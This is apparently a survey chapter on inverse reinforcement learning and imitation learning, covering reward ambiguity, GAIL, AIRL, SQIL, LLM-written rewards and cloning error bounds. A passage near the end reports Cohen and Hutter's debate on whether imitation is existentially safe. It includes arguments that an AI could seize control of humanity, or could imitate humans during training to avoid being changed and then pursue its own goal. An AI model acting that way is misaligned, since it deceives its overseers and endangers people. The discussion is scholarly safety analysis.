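Villin and colleagues also tested 100 random mazes with three goals. Active choice without the initial phase needed 20 runs to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. Active choice often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal teacher wanders at random in such a maze, which reveals that all the reachable cells have the same reward. All these tests used small environments and a teacher who was soft-optimal by construction.

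### Using an estimated reward in a new environment

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies the errors that remain after the learner has settled on one reward. It resolves the ambiguity about the reward with an anchor, which is an action (or a mix of actions) whose reward the analyst fixes in every state. In a medical task, the anchor could be giving no treatment.

In the go/stay example, the result depends heavily on the anchor. If the reward for staying in A is fixed at 0, assuming a reward of 2.12 for waiting in B leads to the journey reward, and assuming 2.34 leads to the destination reward. This difference of 0.22 changes the share of "go" on the rewired map from 88% to 50%. Fixing both anchors at 0, which might look neutral, gives going a reward of about 21 and implies that the teacher would almost never stay.

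If the anchor is right, there are two ways to plan in a new environment. The modular method estimates the reward from the demonstrations, then plans as if the estimate were exact. The coupled method does both together, so it can still adjust the estimated reward while it plans. This adjustment cancels, to a first approximation, the effect of imperfect fitting in the original environment, but not the errors from estimating either environment's transitions. For both methods, the guaranteed bound on the squared error in the action values shrinks slowly, with the square root of the amount of data from each environment.

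The experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, in which the original and new environments had different transitions, discount factors and amounts of randomness. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one. In the setting with the least randomness, coupling reduced the squared error in the state values from 83.38 to 6.74, but reduced regret only from 0.171 to 0.168. In this simulator, coupling therefore made forecasts of how well a policy would do much more accurate, but made little difference to the quality of the treatments chosen.

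### Which ambiguities matter for which use

The wrong rewards in the windy grid did no harm, but the negated reward was disastrous. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general rule for telling such cases apart. A kind of data is sufficient for a given use of the reward if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use.

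Skalse and colleagues also let rewards depend on the next state. This adds a form of ambiguity, which they call $S'$-redistribution, that Cao and colleagues' formula does not include. If an action can lead to either of two states, the reward for reaching the first can be raised and the reward for reaching the second lowered without changing the average. Outcomes that never occur can have any reward.

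| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution |
| Runs of a soft-optimal policy | The same, plus rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of runs | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of pieces of runs | At least scale and rewards for impossible transitions |

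The lesson of the 88-12 split also applies to the last two rows. A judge who always prefers the better piece reveals only how the pieces rank. If the judge errs more often when the pieces are closer in value, the error rate also shows how far apart they are. As with actions, this works only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly. Skalse and Abate point out that data from people differ noticeably from data simulated with the standard models of a teacher.

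Nearly every kind of data in the classification is sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they can show that a sure prize is better than nothing and worse than a larger prize, but not whether it is better than a gamble between the larger prize and nothing. Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity about the reward whenever each rules out rewards that the other allows.

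Transferring a learned reward to a new environment is much harder. Skalse and colleagues prove this limit for any pair of environments, such as a simulator and a real workshop. For any choice of average reward values where the transitions differ, some reward has those averages in the new environment and still fits the original data perfectly. This holds even if the learner knows the teacher's exact action values, and therefore also if it knows only the policy.

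This result is consistent with the guarantees for several teachers, because those assume a reward that depends only on the state and action. The courier's reward doesn't meet that assumption, since the 10 she gets for arriving at the customer depends on where her action takes her. If we watch her on many maps where the second stretch of the left road always ends at the customer, we learn nothing about her reward for ending that stretch at a barrier, however much the other roads vary.

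## Simulated robots rewarded by a classifier or a simple rule

A simulated four-legged robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so its engineers can't list its states or count how often a teacher chose each action in each state. They also may not know which features make a good gait. Researchers therefore began to use neural networks to produce the reward. In adversarial imitation, the network is a classifier trained to distinguish the teacher's steps from the learner's, and the learner gets a higher reward for steps that look like the teacher's.

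### The classifier as a reward

The best-known method of this kind is GAIL, from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They first prove that inferring a reward with maximum entropy and then training on it amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the teacher's. The penalty on rewards during inference determines how closeness is measured, and without a penalty the match is exact. The reward keeps the learner from taking any step more or less often than the teacher, so an engineer who only wants the policy doesn't need the reward after training.

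An exact match is the wrong goal when the teacher's recording is short. Most state-action pairs are missing from it, so the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon choose a softer penalty, which leads to the classifier. Let $D(s,a)$ be its estimate of the probability that a step came from the teacher. (The original paper defines $D$ the other way round.) The classifier maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1 - D(s,a))].$$

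In each round, the learner acts in the simulator, the classifier takes a training step on the teacher's and learner's data, and the learner updates its policy using the reward $-\ln(1-D)$. The policy update is a natural-gradient step that limits how far the policy can move.

For any one pair, the classifier's best output balances how often the teacher and the learner produce it:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

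Suppose the courier always turns left at the junction and the learner initially turns left half the time. For the left turn, $D^*$ is $1/(1+0.5)$, or 2/3, which gives a reward of 1.10. For the right turn, both $D^*$ and the reward are 0. The learner therefore turns left more often. When it turns left 90% of the time, the reward for turning left has fallen to 0.75, and at 100% it is 0.69.

At a perfect match, $D$ is 1/2 for every step that the teacher and learner take, so the final reward is constant. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives this as the reason GAIL's classifier is unsuitable as a reward. For steps that neither takes, such as the courier's right turn, the formula is zero divided by zero, and the output depends on how the network happens to generalise. The learner has a good policy at this point, but the classifier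 no longer contains any information about the task, so it provides no useful reward to plan with if roadworks close the left road.

GAIL copies policies well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks. The teacher was trained on a known reward, and each recorded run contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the larger simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the teacher's performance, on a scale where acting at random scores 0. On a humanoid, it matched the teacher with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on an arm-reaching task.

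How well cloning compares with GAIL depends on how the recordings were prepared. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive when it has complete recordings. GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded steps, but may need up to 25 million steps of practice in the simulator.

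### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would still be useful after training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the learner's own action probabilities into the classifier:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The network only has to output $f$. When the learner matches the teacher perfectly, $D$ is still 1/2, but now this means $\exp f(s,a) = \pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the teacher's policy. The learner's reward is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \ln\pi$. Averaged over the learner's actions, the second term is the usual bonus for randomness, so the learner becomes soft-optimal for $f$.

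This is an improvement on a constant, but the log-policy, like the copying reward, contains nothing beyond the policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Ideally, $h$ captures the value of each state and $g$ captures only the reward. Engineers then discard $h$ and train on $g$ in the new environment.

Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if some other state can lead to either of them in one step. The proof also assumes that the teacher is soft-optimal and that training reaches its optimum.

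The courier's map shows why the links matter. After the junction, each stretch of road leads to only one place, so a reward of 10 for being at the customer's door and a reward of 10 for being on the last stretch before it lead to the same choices on the open map. Both rewards depend only on the state. When roadworks block the end of the left road, an agent with the second reward still collects 10 on that last stretch, so it drives to the barrier. Splitting $f$ can't prevent this, because the courier's choices on the open map are the same under both rewards.

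The linking result also needs transitions to be deterministic. Fu and colleagues state a version without this requirement, but it can fail. Suppose a world has two states, and every action leads to either state with equal probability. The states count as linked, but a soft-optimal teacher acts the same way under every reward that depends only on the state.

The method worked in less awkward random environments. Fu and colleagues generated tasks with 16 states, 4 actions and random transitions, where only state 0 carried a reward. When $g$ depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent trained on that reward acted optimally after they changed the transitions. When $g$ could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the retrained agent did only slightly better than random.

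### A moved wall and two disabled legs

The robot experiments repeat this test in settings where the answer can't be worked out by hand. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The teacher has to go around the left side of a wall, but in the test the opening is on the right. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. GAIL's policy took the old route, which was now blocked, and scored -29.9 on the true reward. Agents trained on rewards that could depend on the action also took the old route.

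In the second test, the teacher is a four-legged "ant" that runs forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The original ant runs sideways relative to its body. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeats the test, explains that the crippled ant can't move this way, so it has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. The scores measure the true reward, averaged over five runs.

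| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from a classifier of whole runs | -43.4 |
| Policy copied by GAIL | -58.8 |

The copied policy did well on the intact ant, scoring 1,358.7 against the teacher's 1,537.9, but it failed to move the disabled ant forwards. AIRL's reward contained enough information about the task for the disabled ant to learn a new gait, as advocates of learning a reward had promised.

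However, the ant trained on AIRL's reward earned only about 41% as much as the one trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as optimal or near-optimal, which is hard to reconcile with a shortfall of 185 points. The recovered reward could contain errors or be harder to learn from, and we can't tell from the score which caused the shortfall. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because the AIRL agent trained on the disabled body, while the copied policy had no training on it.

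The classifier of whole runs scored only 460.6 on the intact ant, so its failure on the disabled ant is weak evidence about transfer.

Restricting the reward to the state hurts performance when there is no transfer. On a running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, probably because the standard reward for this task includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. An engineer therefore has to choose between a reward that can represent the task and one that might transfer, usually without knowing what the intended reward depends on.

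Later repetitions suggest that the results also depend on the alteration and the training method. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but -11.6 on an ant with all its legs doubled in length. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two standard reinforcement learning algorithms inside AIRL: PPO, which learns from the current policy's runs, and SAC, which also reuses old ones. The reward recovered with SAC was not fully separated from the original environment. The best results came from recovering the reward with PPO and then training on it with SAC in the new environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same combination and adds an ant with doubled legs to the tests.

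### When a constant reward is not harmless

In the corridor and go/stay examples, adding a constant to every reward changed nothing because the task never ended. Many robot tasks do end, when the robot falls over or reaches its target, and most adversarial methods implicitly assign zero reward afterward. The sign of the constant then determines whether the learner tries to end the task.

GAIL's usual reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, is always positive. With $D = 1/2$ it pays 0.69 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a run that never ends is worth $0.69/(1-0.99)$, or about 69.3, while finishing after 10 steps is worth

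$$0.693 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 6.6.$$

The other common choice, $\ln D$, is always negative and reverses the preference.

| Reward per step at $D = 1/2$ | Never finishing | Finishing after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D) = 0.69$ | 69.3 | 6.6 |
| $\ln D = -0.69$ | -69.3 | -6.6 |
| $\ln D - \ln(1-D) = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

The courier's trip shows how this can mislead. Without discounting, a reward of 0.69 per step makes the right road worth 2.77 and the left road 1.39, so an agent retrained on it would take the longer road. A reward of -0.69 per step sends the agent left, the way the courier would go. If the left road is blocked, the positive reward leads to a delivery and the negative one leads to the barrier, because both agents respond only to the length of the trip.

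Kostrikov and colleagues show that the problem can arise before the match is perfect. In their example, the teacher goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best classifier gives $D = 1/2$ for the step from 1 to 2, $D = 2/3$ for the step to the goal and $D = 0$ for the step back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the looping run earns 2.44 and the teacher's run 1.78. (The paper uses base-10 logarithms for the individual rewards, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The teacher's run earns more only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.73.

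Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much of GAIL's success the reward's sign alone could explain. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot earns a bonus for every step it stays upright. When they replaced the trained classifier with one that always output 0.5, the robot scored around 1,000 without any demonstrations, about a third of the teacher's score and better than behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything about what the teacher wanted.

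The same positive reward did not work on tasks that should end quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People demonstrated the tasks 600 times with a virtual-reality controller, but the arm completely failed to learn them.

AIRL's reward, $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, can be positive or negative and is zero when the learner matches the teacher, but an untrained learner can still learn to end the run early instead of imitating. The classifier easily tells it apart from the teacher, so most of its steps have negative rewards.

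*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* solves this by treating the end of a run as a state with its own reward. After finishing, the agent enters a state it can't leave, marked by an extra input to the classifier, and the classifier compares how the teacher and learner reach it. If $D$ is 1/2 there too, an agent that finishes after 10 steps collects another 62.7 in reward, for a total of 69.3, the same as if it never finished. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. The method also reuses old runs, which cut the amount of practice by a factor of about 10. Rewarding the end state removes an unintended preference, but the final classifier still doesn't indicate which outcome is better.

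### One point for doing what the teacher did

If a reward that ends up constant can train a good policy, the classifier may not be necessary. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) replaces it with a fixed rule that gives a reward of 1 to every recorded step of the teacher's and 0 to every step the learner takes. The learner trains on equal numbers of both using soft Q-learning, which can learn from steps that someone else took.

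SQIL's reward is close to the copying reward, but the copying reward assumes that the teacher's action is known in every state, while SQIL gives no reward in states outside the recording. A learner that has strayed from the teacher's path can therefore get more reward only by returning to it. Behavioural cloning lacks this incentive because it doesn't take into account where an action leads.

SQIL is also closer to GAIL than its fixed rewards suggest. When the learner takes one of the teacher's actions, that action enters the data a second time with a reward of 0. If the learner's data came only from its current policy, the average reward for a step would be $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, which is the output of GAIL's best classifier. If the learner matched the teacher perfectly, this average would be 1/2 everywhere. Reddy and colleagues also note that the reward for imitating the teacher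 fades during training, and that sampling equally from the teacher's and learner's data keeps it from falling below 1/2. They recommend ending training once the error in the action values stops falling.

The main tests changed the learner's starting position. In a racing game, the car started at a right angle to the track, which never happened in the recordings. In a lunar landing game, the craft started somewhere the teacher had not visited. The racing scores are average rewards, and the landing scores are success rates.

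| Learner | Racing, usual start | Racing, new start | Landing, usual start | Landing, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 698 | -45 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GAIL | -66 | -97 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Teacher | 704 | 480 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The cloned car tended to drive straight ahead into the grass, while the SQIL car turned back onto the road. GAIL failed at racing even from the usual start, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a classifier on images. When they set SQIL's discount factor to zero in the landing game, so that the learner ignored where its actions led, SQIL's success rate from the new start fell to 0.41.

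These results show that a learner can recover from unfamiliar states without inferring the teacher's reward. But SQIL's training included the new starting positions, so this test differs from the one with the disabled ant, where only the reward was transferred. Reddy and colleagues leave recovering the teacher's reward to future work, and have not proved that SQIL matches the teacher's occupancy measure, even with unlimited data.

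SQIL landed reliably in the landing game, where success ends the run, even though its reward is never negative. Such a reward could discourage finishing, since 1/2 per step makes never finishing worth 50 and finishing after 10 steps worth 4.8. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to this choice of reward, although only a few tasks support that.

Their Atari experiments confirm the sign bias in GAIL. In Breakout and Space Invaders, losing a life ends a run, so a reward for staying alive suits the game. The original GAIL, with its always-positive reward, beat SQIL on Breakout and matched it on Space Invaders. The version without the bias did worse than SQIL on both. In Pong, where runs end less often, SQIL beat both versions.

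### Rewards that fit the recording but miss the task

In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) argue against looking for the reward that best fits the demonstrations, as GAIL and AIRL do. They define a task by an ordering of policies and a set of acceptable policies, each better than every unacceptable one. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable policy. This demands less than recovering the intended reward, since the teacher doesn't have to be optimal under an aligned reward.

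Policy matching gives the courier weights of 0 for a delivery and -1 for a step. These weights fail this test on the blocked map, where only delivering is acceptable. They already fit the original recording perfectly, so trying to improve the fit would not reveal the problem.

Zhou and Li's method, PAGAR, keeps a whole set of candidate rewards, consisting of all those under which the best policy beats the teacher by no more than a chosen margin. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over this set $\mathcal{R}$:

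$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\, \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big],$$

where $J_r$ is the return under reward $r$. In practice, one policy is the learner and a second approximates the best policy under the current reward. A search then looks for the candidate reward that makes the gap between them as large as possible.

We can do this by hand for the courier on the blocked map, with reward A and the weights $(0, -1)$ as the two candidates. Going left has a regret of 8 under reward A and 0 under the other. Going right has a regret of 0 under reward A and 2 under the other. If the learner must pick one road, it goes right and delivers. If it can randomise, it goes right 80% of the time, which limits its regret to 1.6 under either reward.

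The answer depends on which rewards are in the set, including their scale. The weights $(0, -10)$ also fit a courier who always goes left. Replacing $(0, -1)$ with these weights raises the regret of going right to 20, and a learner that has to pick one road then goes to the barrier. Being cautious about which reward is right doesn't help if a misleading one has too much weight in the set.

Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable if the set includes aligned rewards, these rewards separate good policies from bad ones by a wide enough gap, and some policy does reasonably well under every reward in the set. They expect these conditions to be easier to meet in tasks that either succeed or fail. But an engineer who doesn't know the intended reward can't check them directly. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it according to how well the learner does, which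 requires someone who can recognise success. They report that PAGAR outperformed standard methods with few demonstrations and in transfer tests.

### Rewards written as code

An engineer could check a readable reward more easily. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a large language model writes the reward as a short Python program. The method gives the model recordings of the teacher and of a random agent, and asks for functions that score the teacher's states higher. It then measures each program with AIRL's classification objective, keeps the best ones and asks the model to revise them, showing it the states they scored badly. An agent can then train on the best program, and the agent's runs become new negative examples.

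The main tests used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with tasks such as fetching a ball or opening a door. With eight teacher recordings per task, the programs reached an accuracy of 1.0 on recordings held back for testing. They scored every teacher state above every negative one, but many wrong rewards could do the same. In a separate test on phone apps, the teacher's recordings came from the Clock app and the negative examples from other apps, so a program that only detected the Clock app might also separate them.

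Training agents on the programs is a harder test. The table compares success rates for agents trained on the true reward, on GAIL's classifier with 2,000 recordings per task, and on GRACE's programs.

| BabyAI task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object by location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
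| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| All tasks together | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE usually did about as well as the true reward. The clearest exception is opening the matching door, where agents trained with GRACE succeeded less than half as often as those trained with the true reward, despite the perfect accuracy score. Sapora and colleagues invented that task and two others in case the language model had already seen the standard ones in its training data. On the other new task in the table, even the true reward led to success only 9% of the time, so that task is a poor test of whether GRACE found the right reward. If GRACE relies on the language model's familiarity with a task, we would expect it to do worse on a new one like the matching door, but one task is too little to show that it does.

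The labels also gave GRACE a hint about what mattered. BabyAI runs end on success, so Sapora and colleagues labelled only the last state of each teacher recording as positive, for both GRACE and GAIL. GRACE's programs therefore had to recognise a finished task, which is much easier than working out from a whole run which parts the teacher cared about.

A correct program could still be a poor training signal. In a task that involved opening two doors, an early program rewarded the right outcome, but the agent got stuck before reaching it. Sapora and colleagues then showed the model the program's scores along complete teacher runs and asked for a reward that rose steadily as the agent approached the goal. With this new reward, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often.

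GRACE did better than the classifiers on some simulated robots and worse on others. An ant trained on GRACE's best program scored 6,085, compared with 6,239 for the true reward and 4,308 for AIRL. On the humanoid, GRACE's best score was 5,921, while GAIL and AIRL each reached about 6,500 with 200 recordings. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's body.

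## A robot that cannot do what its teacher does

Fu and colleagues' disabled ant could not run sideways as its teacher had, however well it was trained. A learner with a different body, weaker sensors or a smaller neural network may be unable to bring its policy mismatch to zero. When it can't, the training method determines which mistakes it makes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. In 95% of trials, a human stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does. Christiano argues that for many natural definitions of "best", the robot's best imitation of the human is to fail every time.

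We can check this by letting $q$ be the robot's failure rate. The three possible outcomes are a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse. The human produces them with probabilities 0.95, 0 and 0.05, and the robot with probabilities 0, $1-q$ and $q$.

Christiano's first measure is the probability that the robot and the human do the same thing. They can agree only when both fail, which has probability $0.05q$, so the robot maximizes this measure by failing 100% of the time.

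His second measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the robot's behaviour $R$ to the human's behaviour $H$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, H) = \sum_x R(x)\ln\frac{R(x)}{H(x)},$$

which is infinite if the robot ever does something the human never does. Since the human never stacks slowly, it is finite only at $q = 1$, where it equals $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence in the other direction, which likelihood-based cloning minimises, is infinite for every $q$ because the robot never stacks fast. Giving fast stacks a tiny fixed probability would make it finite, but the best policy would still never stack slowly, because the recordings contain no slow stacks.

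The third measure is how hard it is to tell the robot from the human, and the result depends on how we score the judge. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which corresponds to the classifier in adversarial imitation, falls steadily as $q$ rises. Total variation distance, which corresponds to the accuracy of the best possible guess after one trial, is 0.95 for every $q$ from 0.05 up. The judge is therefore right 97.5% of the time whether the robot fails in 5% of trials or in all of them, so by this measure Christiano's claim holds only as a tie.

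| Measure | $q=0$ | $q=0.05$ | $q=1$ | Best $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same thing | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 |
| KL divergence, robot to human | Infinite | Infinite | 3.0 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.593 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Any from 0.05 up |
| Squared mismatch | 1.905 | 1.805 | 1.805 | 0.525 |
| Stacks per trial | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

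If we treat the three outcomes as actions, the robot that minimises Neu and Szepesvári's squared mismatch fails 52.5% of the time, because splitting its trials between slow stacks and collapses avoids a very large difference from the teacher on any one outcome. Only the reward for stacked blocks selects a robot that always stacks.

An engineer could also record only whether the blocks end up stacked. The robot could then match the human perfectly by failing 5% of the time. But the engineer would be deciding in advance that speed doesn't matter, which is a judgement about the reward.

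### Imitation or maximisation

Christiano says a copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. But we want the robot to stack slowly, which the human never demonstrates. Christiano concludes that this kind of imitation does not guarantee that the robot will do only what the human would, and that we should not even want that guarantee.

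His remedy is for the robot to maximise either a reward it infers or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The inferred reward may be wrong in this example, because the human never had to choose between a slow stack and a collapse. A reward that ranks the slow stack below the collapse fits the recordings just as well as one that ranks it above. A rater can settle the matter by watching a slow stack and scoring it.

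A robot that maximises a reward or a rater's score searches for whatever earns the most, including actions no human would take, so any error in the reward or the rater's judgement becomes part of its goal. Christiano calls maximisation a sensible response, but he wants to avoid some of its possible problems and thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) takes a more favourable view of imitation. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would accept human extinction. A learner that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. They expect an advanced learner to imitate humans well, so they consider this outcome very unlikely.

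Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary. In one, David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal optimally" may describe some human actions more simply than "achieve it as a human would", and that the optimal way could involve seizing control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to fit all its data, and that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success.

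Another argument, adapted from work by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a goal-directed part of the network might imitate humans during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would only approve the output of another part that does the imitating, and that training would tend to replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They say their answer is not conclusive because it depends on how the network is built.

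None of the six is the block-stacking problem. Christiano assumes that most realistic systems can't match a human exactly in any rich domain, while Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced system will come close. Both could be right if the remaining differences are harmless. One way to define "close enough" is by the total variation distance between the learner's and the human's distributions over whole runs. If that distance is 0.001, anything the human never does has a probability of at most 0.001 in the learner's runs. The block-stacking robot's distance is at least 0.95, so this limit rules out almost nothing for it.

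The KL divergence from robot to human gives a stricter guarantee, because it is finite only if the robot never does anything the human never does. The robot that always fails is useless, but it meets this condition.

The two papers also disagree about the remedy. Cohen and Hutter consider imitation safe, but they see reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term as an extinction risk and would restrict them. Christiano's switch to maximisation could move a system from the first kind towards the second.

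### Small errors over long runs

Cohen and Hutter's premise is about the learner's behaviour as a whole, but engineers usually train and test imitation one action at a time. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how small errors can add up. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the teacher visits. If $C$ is the expected total cost, then

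$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound grows with $T^2$ because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, and it can take the learner into states missing from the recordings, where it may go wrong on every remaining step. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most any policy could incur, so it guarantees nothing.

Actual losses can be smaller but still serious. Suppose a robot walks along a beam, falls off with probability 1% on each step, and then lies on the floor with a penalty of 1 per step. Its expected penalty is 0.53 over 10 steps and 37 over 100 steps, so making the task 10 times as long makes the penalty about 70 times as large. In an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. It is wrong 1% of the time when the previous item is correct.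 When it has to use its own predictions instead, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps on average.

The bound improves if $\epsilon$ measures the error in the states the learner itself visits:

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon.$$

$u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. With $u = 1$, the extra cost in the example is at most 1. If the teacher needs a few steps to recover, $u$ is a little larger. On the beam, where no one can recover from a fall, $u$ can be close to 100 and the advantage disappears.

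To obtain such a policy, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, first trains one on ordinary demonstrations. The learner then acts, the teacher labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the algorithm adds these labels to the data and trains again. The $\epsilon$ in its guarantee is the lowest error that any policy available to the learner achieves on all the collected data. If the learner can't represent the teacher's policy, this error may stay large however many rounds it trains.

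### When the learner can match the teacher

For learners that can match their teacher, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning is better than the $T^2\epsilon$ bound suggests. For likelihood-based cloning of a teacher who always takes the same action in a given state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

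where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. With 1,000 policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most about 8.5% of $R$ with 95% confidence, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof is based on whole runs. If the learner takes the same actions as the teacher throughout a run, it earns the same reward. Otherwise, it loses at most $R$. The probability of a departure is the same along the teacher's runs as along the learner's, so switching between them adds nothing to the bound. If each step's reward is at most 1, a 1% chance of any departure in a 100-step run lowers the expected reward by at most 1. On the beam, the 1% chance of falling applied to every step, so the chance of falling at some point in 100 steps was 63%.

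Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by cloning trained agents on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they scaled the rewards to remove the effect of task length, the loss did not grow as tasks got longer.

The result requires the learner to use one policy, or at least shared parameters, throughout the run. If it learns a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the task and the extra factor returns. A teacher who acts with some randomness is also harder to match, and in the worst case the loss then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Most importantly here, the learner's options must include the teacher's policy. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to learners whose options don't include it, but leave a thorough study of that case to others.

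### When it cannot

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It divides the gap between learner and teacher into errors from imperfect search, too few demonstrations and misspecification, which here means that no policy available to the learner matches the teacher's. More data and computing power reduce only the first two. A self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot can't copy human movements exactly. Even two robots of the same model differ because of wear and manufacturing flaws.

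If data is the only concern, imitation is still possible. The researchers' algorithm STILE assumes known transitions and looks for the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the recordings. With high probability its loss is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\|d^\pi - d^{\pi_E}\|_1$$

plus a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Here $d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the block example, treating each trial as a single step, the distance is twice the total variation, or 1.9. The bound is therefore 5.7, although the largest possible loss is 1. Every failure rate from 5% to 100% also gives the same distance, so STILE has no reason to pick a robot that stacks.

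STILE also has to compare every pair of policies, which is impossible when the policies are neural networks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable in general. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy using a number of interactions that grows only polynomially with task length, even if it can query the teacher.

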